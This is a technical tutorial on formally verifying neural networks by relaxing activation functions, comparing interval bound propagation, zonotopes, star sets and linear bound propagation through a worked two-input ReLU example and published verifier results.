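# Relaxing activation functions to verify neural networks: tightness against cost

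## Sound approximation of a network's outputs

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Testing cannot do this because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and each test examines only one. Proof is needed partly because a very slight change to an image can change a classifier's answer, a well-known weakness. Networks that act as controllers raise the same concern. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is close and on a collision course.

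A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Many verifiers replace the functions that make a network difficult to reason about with simpler shapes that are certain to contain them, then reason about those shapes instead. This saves computing time but loses accuracy, and much of the research on verification concerns how much accuracy is lost for the time saved.

### Networks, regions and margins

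A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies an activation function to each result. In symbols, it maps x to σ(Wx + b), where the matrix W holds the weights, the vector b holds the constants (the biases), and σ is the activation function. The map from x to Wx + b is affine, meaning linear apart from the added constant. Each entry of Wx + b, together with its activation, is a neuron. The most common activation function in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer usually has no activation function. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

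The region of interest is commonly a perturbation ball of radius ε around a given input x0. It contains every x whose entries each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. With distance measured this way, the ball is a box, and each pixel value in an image can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

Robustness then has a short definition. Let t be the class that the network assigns to x0, and let f_j(x) be the score of class j at x. The margin of t over j is f_t(x) − f_j(x), and the network is robust at x0 if

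min over all x in the ball and all j ≠ t of [ f_t(x) − f_j(x) ] > 0.

Any positive lower bound on this minimum proves robustness, so a verifier does not have to find the minimum itself (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*). Because each margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer, one can treat it as the single output of a slightly altered network. Verification then becomes the problem of bounding one number from below.

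Other requirements have the same general form, in which a condition on the inputs must guarantee a condition on the outputs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) expresses several in the same logical language, including the requirement that a small network give the same answers as the large one it is meant to replace.

### A small example

One network is small enough to work out by hand and already shows most of what relaxations do. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [0, 1], so the region is a ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, 0.5). Let

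a = x1 − x2 and c = ReLU(a).

The network has two outputs:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + c,

|x1 − x2| = 2c − a.

Checking two cases confirms both identities. If x1 is at least x2, then c equals a, and the outputs are x1 and a. If x1 is smaller, then c is 0, and the outputs are x2 and −a. The true range of each output is [0, 1]. Both outputs are 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0).

To fit the layered form, the hidden layer needs two more neurons, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), which pass the inputs on unchanged because neither input is ever negative. (Bollig's network for the maximum works on all real inputs and recovers x2 as ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).) The two outputs depend on the same nonlinear quantity c and differ only in the affine step that follows it. If a relaxation of c gives good bounds for one output and poor bounds for the other, the difference must come from how that step combines c with the inputs.

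### Why activation functions make the problem hard

Verification would be easy without activation functions, because a chain of affine maps is itself one affine map. The minimum of such a map over a box can be computed in a single pass by setting each input to its lower end if its coefficient is positive and to its upper end if it is negative. For a = x1 − x2, this gives a minimum of −1 at (0, 1), and the opposite choice gives a maximum of 1. If the region has slanted sides, linear programming (the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints) solves the problem in polynomial time. Bollig concludes from this that verification takes polynomial time for networks whose only activation is the identity.

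A ReLU is not affine over all inputs because its graph bends at 0. Suppose a verifier has proved that a ReLU's input always lies between l and u, which are called the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the ReLU is affine over the region, and the neuron is stable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because the bounds allow it to be on for some inputs and off for others. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for a, so that neuron is unstable, while the two that carry x1 and x2 forward are stable.

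With one unstable neuron, the network is affine on each side of the line x1 = x2, so two linear programs are enough to settle any question about either output. But n unstable neurons produce up to 2^n cases, each a linear problem. Katz and colleagues report that this growth also occurs in practice, so that enumerating the cases works only for very small networks. The aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300 cases, more than 10^90.

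Many of these combinations may be impossible, and a clever search can discard others early. But there is good reason to doubt that any search avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input satisfies given linear constraints while its output satisfies others. A polynomial-time method for this problem would yield one for many other problems for which nobody has found one. If the output constraints describe a violation, the problem is to decide whether a violation exists. Establishing that none exists is coNP-complete, as Bollig notes, and is no easier.

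Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified and repaired gaps in the original proof. They trace the difficulty to determining whether each ReLU is on or off. Once these states are fixed, linear programming can solve the remaining problem, so verification takes polynomial time for networks in which the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. They also prove that the problem remains NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

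Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time relaxation can come within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network. For networks with few inputs, the obvious method is to enumerate the pieces on which the network is affine. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, this takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), times a polynomial in the size of the problem. They also show that this is essentially the best possible running time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, a widely believed conjecture that certain basic logical problems require exponential time.

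These statements concern the worst case. Exact verifiers succeed on some real networks, as Reluplex did on the aircraft controllers, but they are slow. Salman and colleagues say that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input to a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

### Soundness, completeness and tightness

A verifier can declare a false property proved or, less seriously, fail to prove a true one. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every property correctly. Reluplex is both sound and complete. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown".

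A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, so soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. A useful incomplete verifier also needs tightness, which is how closely its computed output bounds approach the true range. For the maximum in the example, upper bounds of 1, 1.1 and 3 are all sound, but 1 is exact, 1.1 is fairly tight and 3 is loose. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) defines completeness itself in terms of bounds, as the ability to give exact ones in all cases. The two definitions are compatible for properties that set a limit on an output, because knowing the exact range is enough to decide whether the network stays within the limit.

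Sound but incomplete verifiers usually rely on over-approximation. Let X be the input region and f(X) the set of outputs the network produces on it. Because f(X) may have a complicated shape, the verifier computes a simpler set S that contains it. If every point of S meets the requirement, so does every point of f(X), and the network is verified on X. Researchers have developed this idea in two traditions, which differ more in terminology than in method.

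### Abstract interpretation and convex relaxation

Abstract interpretation came first. Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised it in the late 1970s as a way of reasoning about all possible runs of a computer program at once. It starts with the choice of an abstract domain, a family of shapes such as boxes, each of which a computer can store as a short description. The concretisation function, written γ, takes a description z to the set of points that it stands for. For a box, z is a list of lower and upper limits, and γ(z) is the set of all points within them. Each operation F in the network then needs an abstract transformer F#, a rule that turns a description of the operation's possible inputs into a description of its possible outputs. In the notation of *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), the transformer is sound exactly when

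F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)) for every z in the domain.

In words, if one takes all the points in the shape and applies the real operation to them, the results must fall inside the new shape. The condition survives composition, which is why it suffices to design transformers one operation at a time. If F1# and F2# are both sound, then

F2(F1(γ(z))) ⊆ F2(γ(F1#(z))) ⊆ γ(F2#(F1#(z))),

and the same argument extends to any number of layers. The middle term also shows where accuracy goes. The second operation acts on everything in γ(F1#(z)), including points that the first could never have produced, and those spurious points travel on through the network.

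*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a procedure with three steps: enclose the input region in a shape from the chosen domain, push the shape through the network, and check the result against the requirement. The choice of domain determines most of the computation required. Intervals are fast to compute but give loose bounds. General polyhedra, which allow arbitrary linear inequalities among the variables, are often more precise but require much more computation. In general, there is no single best transformer, because two sound ones may each admit points that the other excludes.

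The second tradition begins from the minimisation of the margin. Treat the value of every neuron as a variable. The network then becomes a list of constraints: an equation z = Wx + b for each affine step and an equation y = σ(z) for each activation. The affine equations are harmless. The activation equations make the feasible set (the set of all assignments that satisfy the constraints) non-convex, so that a straight line between two feasible points may leave it, and linear programming no longer applies. Salman and colleagues therefore replace each activation equation with a pair of inequalities,

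σ_low(z) ≤ y ≤ σ_up(z),

where σ_low is a convex function that lies on or below σ for all z between the pre-activation bounds, and σ_up is a concave function that lies on or above it. The new feasible set is convex and contains the old one. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the relaxed minimum p_relaxed and the true minimum p_true satisfy p_relaxed ≤ p_true. If p_relaxed is positive, the network is robust. The difference p_true − p_relaxed is the price of the relaxation.

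Both traditions take the same step at an activation function. Suppose R is a convex set that contains every pair (z, σ(z)) for z between l and u. R defines a transformer that takes a shape enclosing the possible values of z and returns a shape enclosing every y for which (z, y) lies in R for some such z. This transformer is sound because R contains all the true pairs. Conversely, if a sound transformer turns a convex shape A into a convex shape B, the set of pairs with z in A and y in B is a convex relaxation, since it contains the whole graph of σ over A. In the example, the interval domain turns −1 ≤ a ≤ 1 into 0 ≤ c ≤ 1, and the matching relaxation is the rectangle with those sides in the plane of a and c. The triangle relaxation, the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph over this interval, covers a quarter of that rectangle.

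The pre-activation bounds matter in either formulation. A narrower interval from l to u reduces the gap between the activation function and its enclosure, and if l or u passes 0, the neuron becomes stable and needs no relaxation. The verifier must compute these bounds layer by layer, using relaxations of the earlier layers for every layer after the first. Each bound is its own minimisation or maximisation problem. A practical network can have millions of neurons, and Salman and colleagues point out that there may be millions of these sub-problems, so even a modest amount of computation per neuron can be prohibitive.

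### What follows from a failed proof

Suppose a verifier has to prove the true claim that max(x1, x2) never exceeds 1.2, using a relaxation that allows c = 0.5 when a = 0. The relaxation then permits the assignment x1 = x2 = 1, c = 0.5, for which the output x2 + c is 1.5. No input produces this value, and at (1, 1) the real c is 0 and the real output is 1. But the verifier cannot exclude 1.5, so it returns "unknown". For the false claim that the maximum never exceeds 0.9, the relaxation gives the same upper bound of at least 1.5, and from this bound alone the verifier again returns "unknown".

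A proof can therefore fail whether the property is true or false. Mao and colleagues note that a linear programming solver returns the best bound the constraints permit, without indicating whether any real input attains it. Refuting a property requires an actual input that violates it. The relaxed solution sometimes supplies one, because its values for x1 and x2 are a legitimate input even when the network would not produce its value for c. Running the network at (1, 1) gives 1, which refutes the limit of 0.9 but does not settle whether the limit of 1.2 holds. When a verifier finds neither a proof nor a violating input, the question stays open, so the number of inputs at which it proves robustness is only a lower bound on the number at which the network is robust.

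## Intervals and zonotopes

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation of the relaxations in common use. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer from the input forwards. Zonotopes need more computation because they also track how the neurons depend on one another.

### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a box in two ways and switch between them. For an affine layer they use its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2, both of them vectors. The map from x to Wx + b then gives

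μ' = Wμ + b,

r' = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are needed because each input can lie up to r_i above or below its centre. A weight w_i turns this into a change of up to |w_i| r_i in the output, whatever the sign of w_i, and inputs in a box vary independently, so the largest changes can all happen at once. The new limits are μ' − r' and μ' + r'.

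A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the input limits l and u give the output limits ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The same rule holds for every increasing activation function, including sigmoid and tanh.

An affine layer takes two matrix products in this form, compared with four when working with the limits directly. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole method takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes through the network, and a useful verifier probably couldn't take much less.

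In the example, the inputs have centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius (0.5, 0.5), so a has centre 0 and radius 1. This reproduces the ranges found earlier for a and c, [−1, 1] and [0, 1], which are both exact. The output ranges are not:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + c lies in [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2],

|x1 − x2| = 2c − a lies in [0, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 3].

The true range is [0, 1] in both cases. The ranges of x2 and c were exact, so all of the loss in the maximum comes from the last addition. An output of 2 would require x2 = 1 and c = 1, but c equals 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Because x1 is at most 1, c never exceeds 1 − x2, and this inequality alone would give the correct upper bound of 1. A box cannot represent the inequality because it stores a separate range for each variable, which loses the fact that x2 and c depend on the same input. The absolute difference loses precision for the same reason.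 A value of 3 would require c = 1 and a = −1, but c is 0 when a = −1.

Some of this loss is avoidable at the last layer. Suppose the two outputs are class scores and the verifier needs the margin of the first over the second, which works out to min(x1, x2), with true range [0, 1]. Subtracting the two output intervals gives [−3, 3]. Gowal and colleagues instead combine the last affine layer with the property before bounding anything. Here

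(x2 + c) − (2c − a) = x1 − c,

so x2 cancels and the interval shrinks to [−1, 1]. Earlier layers offer no such shortcut because a ReLU stands between one affine map and the next. Positive and negative weights never cancel in |W|, and intervals therefore tend to widen quickly with depth, although training can adapt a network until its interval bounds are tight.

### Shared noise terms

A zonotope replaces the two limits of each neuron with a formula,

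α0 + α1 ε1 + … + αp εp, with every εi in [−1, 1].

The number α0 is the centre. The εi are noise terms, unknowns that stand for everything that may vary, and the same εi may appear in the formulas of many neurons. These shared terms capture the dependence between neurons. A single neuron's range is α0 plus or minus the sum of the |αi|. Together, the formulas describe a convex polytope that is symmetric about its centre. A box is the special case in which no two neurons share a noise term.

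Affine layers lose nothing, because a weighted sum of such formulas is another formula of the same kind. If the vector v holds the centres and the matrix M holds the coefficients, the layer sends them to Wv + b and WM, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. In the example,

x1 = 0.5 + 0.5 ε1,

x2 = 0.5 + 0.5 ε2,

a = 0.5 ε1 − 0.5 ε2.

A stable ReLU is equally simple, since the verifier either copies the formula or replaces it with 0. An unstable one needs an approximation, because its bent graph is not symmetric about any centre. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual rule, which encloses the graph between two parallel lines.

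To derive it, let z be the neuron's input, with l < 0 < u, and choose a slope λ between 0 and 1. Consider how far the ReLU rises above the line λz. At z = 0 the difference ReLU(z) − λz is 0, and everywhere else it is at least 0. It is greatest at one of the two ends, where it equals −λl on the left and (1 − λ)u on the right. Raising λ increases the left value and lowers the right one, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

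−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

Both are then −ul/(u − l). The output y = ReLU(z) therefore satisfies

λz ≤ y ≤ λz − ul/(u − l).

A zonotope expresses a band of this kind by its middle line and half its height. With μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), the rule is

y = λz + μ + μ ε_new,

where ε_new is a noise term that no other neuron has used yet. Singh and colleagues prove that this choice has the smallest area in the plane of z and y among all zonotope transformers that change only the formula for y.

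For the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. Substituting the formula for a gives

c = 0.25 + 0.25 ε1 − 0.25 ε2 + 0.25 ε3,

x2 + c = 0.75 + 0.25 ε1 + 0.25 ε2 + 0.25 ε3,

2c − a = 0.5 + 0.5 ε3.

| Quantity | True range | Intervals | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| Maximum of x1 and x2 | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] |
| Absolute difference | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] | [0, 1] |
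| Margin of the maximum over the difference | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |

The bounds on the absolute difference are exact because doubling c turns its 0.5a term into a, which the −a in the output cancels. This removes ε1 and ε2 and leaves only the new noise term. In the maximum, c has coefficient 1 and the inputs do not cancel, so the band's full height of 0.5 appears as an error in the upper bound. The value 1.5 occurs at x1 = x2 = 1 with c = 0.5, the same impossible assignment that caused the failed proof above.

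The improvement over interval bounds comes from the slope λ. With λ = 0, the band is a horizontal strip, c becomes 0.5 + 0.5 ε3, which contains no input terms, and the bounds on the two outputs return to the interval results of [0, 2] and [−1, 3].

In the first row of the table, the zonotope allows c to be −0.5, whereas plain intervals correctly rule out negative outputs from a ReLU. The lower line of the band passes through the origin with slope 0.5, so at a = −1 it lies 0.5 below the graph of the ReLU. Neither domain is therefore tighter on every neuron. If another ReLU is applied to c, this error makes that ReLU look unstable, and the transformer adds another noise term for a neuron that is actually always on.

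A simple remedy is to compute both interval and zonotope limits and keep the tighter ones for each neuron. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) does this with a box known to contain the true values. Whenever the zonotope extends outside the box, using the tightened limits in the ReLU rule gives a strictly smaller zonotope than using the zonotope's own limits.

### Time and memory

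Intervals need two numbers per neuron, while a zonotope needs one for the centre and one for every noise term. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image may vary, the zonotope starts with 784 noise terms, so the first affine layer takes the equivalent of 785 matrix-vector products, compared with two for intervals. Every unstable ReLU then adds another term that all later layers must process. If a fixed share of the neurons in each layer is unstable, the total work grows roughly with the square of the depth for zonotopes, but linearly for intervals.

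A zonotope analysis slows down as the input region grows, because more neurons become unstable. On a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues' verifier took an average of 5 seconds per image at ε = 0.1, 7 seconds at 0.2 and 17 seconds at 0.3. The share of images that it proved robust fell from 97% to 37% over the same range, although some of this fall may come from images at which the network really is not robust.

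Merging noise terms can also cap the amount of computation, but it loses some of the dependence that they record. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) fixes the complexity of its analysis this way, by limiting the number of independent symbols.

### AI2 and DeepZ

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) took zonotopes, which were already used to analyse ordinary programs, and applied them to neural networks in *AI2*. Their verifier, also named AI2, handles a ReLU by cutting the shape in two where the input is 0, applying the correct affine map to each part, and enclosing both results in one new shape. The method works with any abstract domain that supports cutting, affine maps and merging, which allowed a direct comparison of domains within the same verifier.

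AI2 compared boxes with zonotopes on a network with 9 layers of 200 neurons, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ten images and six strengths of brightening gave 60 robustness properties, of which boxes proved 11 and zonotopes proved 43. On the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, boxes proved 25 and zonotopes proved 35. General polyhedra should have done better, but they took several days even on the smallest networks. Letting AI2 keep up to 64 zonotopes at a time instead of merging them raised the MNIST figure only from 43 to 45.

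With an hour for each property, Reluplex proved none of the 60 properties on that network, though it refuted some. The comparison slightly favors AI2, because refuting a false property is also a correct answer and AI2 was not designed to do that. But AI2 also ran on convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support at the time. The largest of these had 53,000 neurons.

AI2 lost precision when it cut a zonotope in two. The pieces are usually not zonotopes, so AI2 had to enclose each one in a larger shape and then enclose both shapes in another, adding impossible points each time. Singh and colleagues built a verifier, DeepZ, that replaced this procedure with the single formula derived above. On a network of 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was faster and much more precise than AI2. It matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, and ran up to 2.5 times faster.

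DeepZ also had transformers for sigmoid and tanh, and it was sound under floating-point arithmetic because it stored each coefficient as a tiny interval and rounded the ends outwards. Its largest test was a network of 88,500 hidden neurons, where it proved 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1 in an average of 133 seconds. That network had been trained with DiffAI, a method designed to make networks easier to verify, so the result may not carry over to networks trained without it.

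### Star sets and polynomial zonotopes

A star set generalises a zonotope by not requiring the noise terms to range over a full cube. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) defines it as a centre, a list of basis vectors, and a predicate, which is a condition on the vectors' coefficients. In practice the predicate is usually a list of linear inequalities. An affine layer changes only the centre and the vectors. Intersecting the set with a half-space, which is awkward for a zonotope, just adds an inequality to the list.

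A star set can store the triangle relaxation of a ReLU. In the example, adding a variable for c with the constraints c ≥ 0, c ≥ a and c ≤ (a + 1)/2 removes the negative values of c. However, ranges can no longer be computed by adding up absolute values, and each limit needs a linear program. *NNV* (2020) describes a verification tool built on star sets that is designed to solve as few of these programs as possible. Star sets can also be exact if the verifier splits the set at every unstable neuron and keeps both parts, but this brings back the exponential number of cases.

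Polynomial zonotopes relax a different restriction. They allow products and powers of the noise terms, so the shape may be curved and need not be convex. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, approximate each unstable ReLU by a quadratic, one choice being

g(z) = u(z − l)²/(u − l)²,

and add a noise term for the remaining error. In the example g(a) = (a + 1)²/4, and the true c lies between g(a) − 0.25 and g(a). The band is half as high as the zonotope's. Over this curved set the maximum x2 + c reaches at most 1.25, compared with 1.5 before.

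Computing exact bounds on a polynomial zonotope, such as the 1.25 here, takes too long to do for every neuron, so Kochdumper and colleagues use a quick enclosure that bounds each monomial separately. In this example it gives [−0.125, 1.5], which is no better than the ordinary zonotope. The polynomial zonotope helps only if a later step uses its curved shape or the verifier splits the input region. The representation also grows at every layer, because squaring a formula with h terms creates on the order of h² products. For the aircraft networks, the team used quadratics in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest. With splitting, this took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds on five test problems, about as fast as the best competing tool on some of them.

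Their main application is a network that controls a physical system. The network's output repeatedly feeds back into its next input, so a lost dependence adds error at every step. The method was considerably faster than other methods on most of their control benchmarks, though they took the other methods' times from earlier publications.

All of these shapes are still in use, and programs often combine several. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck, which combines zonotopes and star sets with several other methods, came second, and PyRAT, which relies on several kinds of zonotope, came third. NNV came fifth with star sets, which it had also used in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). CORA, which uses zonotopes, came sixth. It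 is also one of the four tools that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare on networks used as controllers in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, and it is the toolbox into which Kochdumper and colleagues built polynomial zonotopes. n2v and nnenum, which also use star sets, came eighth and eleventh.

These rankings are a poor guide to how well the shapes work, because nearly all the tools also search for violating inputs and split problems into cases, only some ran on graphics processors, and nnenum entered only 12 of the benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is built on linear bound propagation.

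## The triangle relaxation and linear bounds for ReLU

Linear bound propagation replaces each activation function with straight lines above and below it. For one ReLU, the tightest set of such lines forms a triangle. A verifier that keeps all three sides of the triangle must solve a linear program. If it keeps only the upper side and one lower line, it can use a much faster calculation, but the result depends on the lower line's slope.

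### The triangle and its area

Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU and y its output, with l < 0 < u. Between l and u the graph consists of two segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Any convex set that contains both segments must contain the triangle with these three corners, so the triangle is the smallest such set. Its sides lie on the lines y = 0 and y = z and on the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). A point is in the triangle exactly when

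y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used these inequalities to build a linear approximation of a whole network.

The side along y = 0 has length |l| and the opposite corner has height u, so the triangle's area is |l|u/2. The vertical gap between the ReLU and the chord is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the chord is −ul/(u − l). The gap is zero at z = l and z = u. If better pre-activation bounds halve both |l| and u, the largest gap halves and the area falls to a quarter.

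A single lower line y ≥ αz is sound for every slope α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. Using it in place of the two lower sides adds a region of area αl²/2 to the left of z = 0 and one of area (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total area is therefore

|l|u/2 + αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

| Relaxation | Area | l = −1, u = 1 | l = −1, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
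| Interval box | u(u − l) | 2 | 12 |
| Zonotope | \|l\|u | 1 | 3 |
| One lower line, slope 0 | u(u − l)/2 | 1 | 6 |
| One lower line, slope 1 | \|l\|(u − l)/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | \|l\|u/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The zonotope always has twice the area of the triangle. With a single lower line of slope α, the area changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. Slope 1 gives the smaller area when u exceeds |l|, as in the last column, because the ReLU is active over most of the interval. When u equals |l|, every slope gives the same area.

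### Why two lower sides need a linear program

In the running example, an exact lower bound on the absolute difference, 2c − a, requires both lower sides of the triangle. The inequality c ≥ 0 alone gives 2c − a ≥ −a, which falls to −1 at (1, 0), and c ≥ a alone gives 2c − a ≥ a, which falls to −1 at (0, 1). Together they show that 2c − a is at least the larger of a and −a, which is never below 0, the true minimum.

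However, the larger of a and −a is not a linear function of the inputs. A layer with n unstable neurons can lead to taking the largest of up to 2^n linear functions, one for each way of choosing a lower side at every neuron. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the number of constraints on one activation can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

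A linear program avoids writing out all these functions by keeping every neuron's value as a variable, with three inequalities for each unstable ReLU. But it has as many variables as the network has activations. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, considered such a program impractical to solve with standard methods for every input and every rival class.

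Computing the pre-activation bounds by linear programming requires solving two more linear programs per neuron. Ehlers obtains initial bounds from interval arithmetic, then minimises and maximises each neuron's value subject to all the triangle constraints. The new bounds give smaller triangles, so the process can be repeated. He also adds the condition for violating the requirement as a constraint, so the bounds need to cover only assignments that satisfy this condition and can be tighter.

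### Substituting backwards

If each neuron has exactly one lower line and one upper line, the bound on the output remains linear all the way back to the input. Suppose a verifier wants a lower bound on w1 y1 + … + wn yn + k, where the yi are the outputs of the last hidden layer. It alternates between two steps:

1. Replace each yi with a line in that neuron's own input zi. If wi is positive, a smaller yi makes the sum smaller, so use the lower line αzi. If wi is negative, use the upper line u(zi − l)/(u − l). If the neuron is stable, yi is simply zi or 0.
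2. Replace each zi with the weighted sum that defines it, and collect the terms so that every neuron in the previous layer has a single coefficient. This step is exact.

Once only the inputs remain, the expression has the form A1 x1 + … + Ad xd + k′. Its minimum over a ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε(|A1| + … + |Ad|). The same procedure with the two lines exchanged gives an upper bound. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) proves that these bounds are sound and gives the corresponding formula for other distances. For Euclidean distance, the length of the vector (A1, …, Ad) replaces the sum of absolute values.

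For the absolute difference, c has coefficient 2, so the verifier uses its lower line:

2c − a ≥ 2αa − a = (2α − 1)a.

Since a ranges over [−1, 1], the lower bound is −|2α − 1|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give −1, while slope 0.5 gives the exact value, 0. The table shows how the slope affects the example's other quantities.

| Quantity | True range | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
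| c | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Maximum of x1 and x2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] |
| Absolute difference | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Margin of the maximum over the difference | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |

In a deeper network, the verifier must collect terms before it chooses a line, because a neuron's coefficient can change sign on the way back. To see this, add a second hidden neuron to the example:

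d = 2c − a − 0.5 and e = ReLU(d).

Let the new output be e − c, with a direct connection carrying c past the second layer. The true minimum is −0.5, which occurs whenever x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.5. With slope 1 at both neurons, the substitution gives

e − c ≥ d − c = c − a − 0.5 ≥ a − a − 0.5 = −0.5.

At first c has coefficient −1, which would require its upper line. Replacing d adds 2c, so the coefficient becomes +1 and the verifier uses the lower line instead. The inputs then cancel and the bound is exact. Intervals give only −1 because they combine the smallest value of e (0) with the largest value of c (1).

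The verifier computes the pre-activation bounds in the same way, treating each neuron in turn as the output. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total time as order m²n³. Almost all of that time goes into the pre-activation bounds, because bounding one final output needs only one row of coefficients at each layer and takes order mn² time.

Backward substitution is greedy because it picks the worst line for each neuron without considering the others, so *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes it as an approximate way to solve a linear program. But *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under mild conditions, backward substitution gives the same bound as a linear programming solver when each neuron has exactly two constraints. The greedy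 choices do not conflict because, for any z between l and u, the relaxation allows y to take any value between its two lines. Any loss compared with the triangle therefore comes from replacing the triangle's two lower sides with one line.

### Fixed rules for the slope

The main early methods all use the triangle's upper side but differ in how they choose the lower line and derive the calculation.

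Fast-Lin, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sets α = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper side. The two lines are then parallel and enclose the same band as the zonotope transformer, which explains why DeepZ matched Fast-Lin's precision. Because the lines are parallel, the choice between them affects only the constant term, so a single backward pass produces the coefficients for both the upper and the lower bound.

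Wong and Kolter arrived at the same slope through duality. Every linear program has a dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint, and any permitted choice of multipliers gives a sound bound on the original optimum. Suppose an unstable neuron's output has a positive coefficient in the expression to be minimised. The multipliers divide that coefficient between the constraints y ≥ z and y ≥ 0. With shares α and 1 − α, the weighted sum of the constraints is y ≥ αz, so choosing the multipliers is the same as choosing the slope of a lower line.

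They showed that one backward pass can evaluate the dual, using a network almost identical to the one that computes gradients during training. Their theorem allows any α between 0 and 1, but in practice they fixed it at u/(u − l) to make the whole pass linear. With this choice, their method uses the same bounding lines as Fast-Lin.

Weng and colleagues measured the largest perturbation radius that each method could certify. On small networks, Fast-Lin and a companion method certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact value found by Reluplex, and ran more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, their radii were within 35% of those from methods based on linear programming, and usually within about 10%, while they ran between 33 and 14,000 times faster. This suggests that solving the linear programs often gained little accuracy for the extra time, at least on the networks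 tested.

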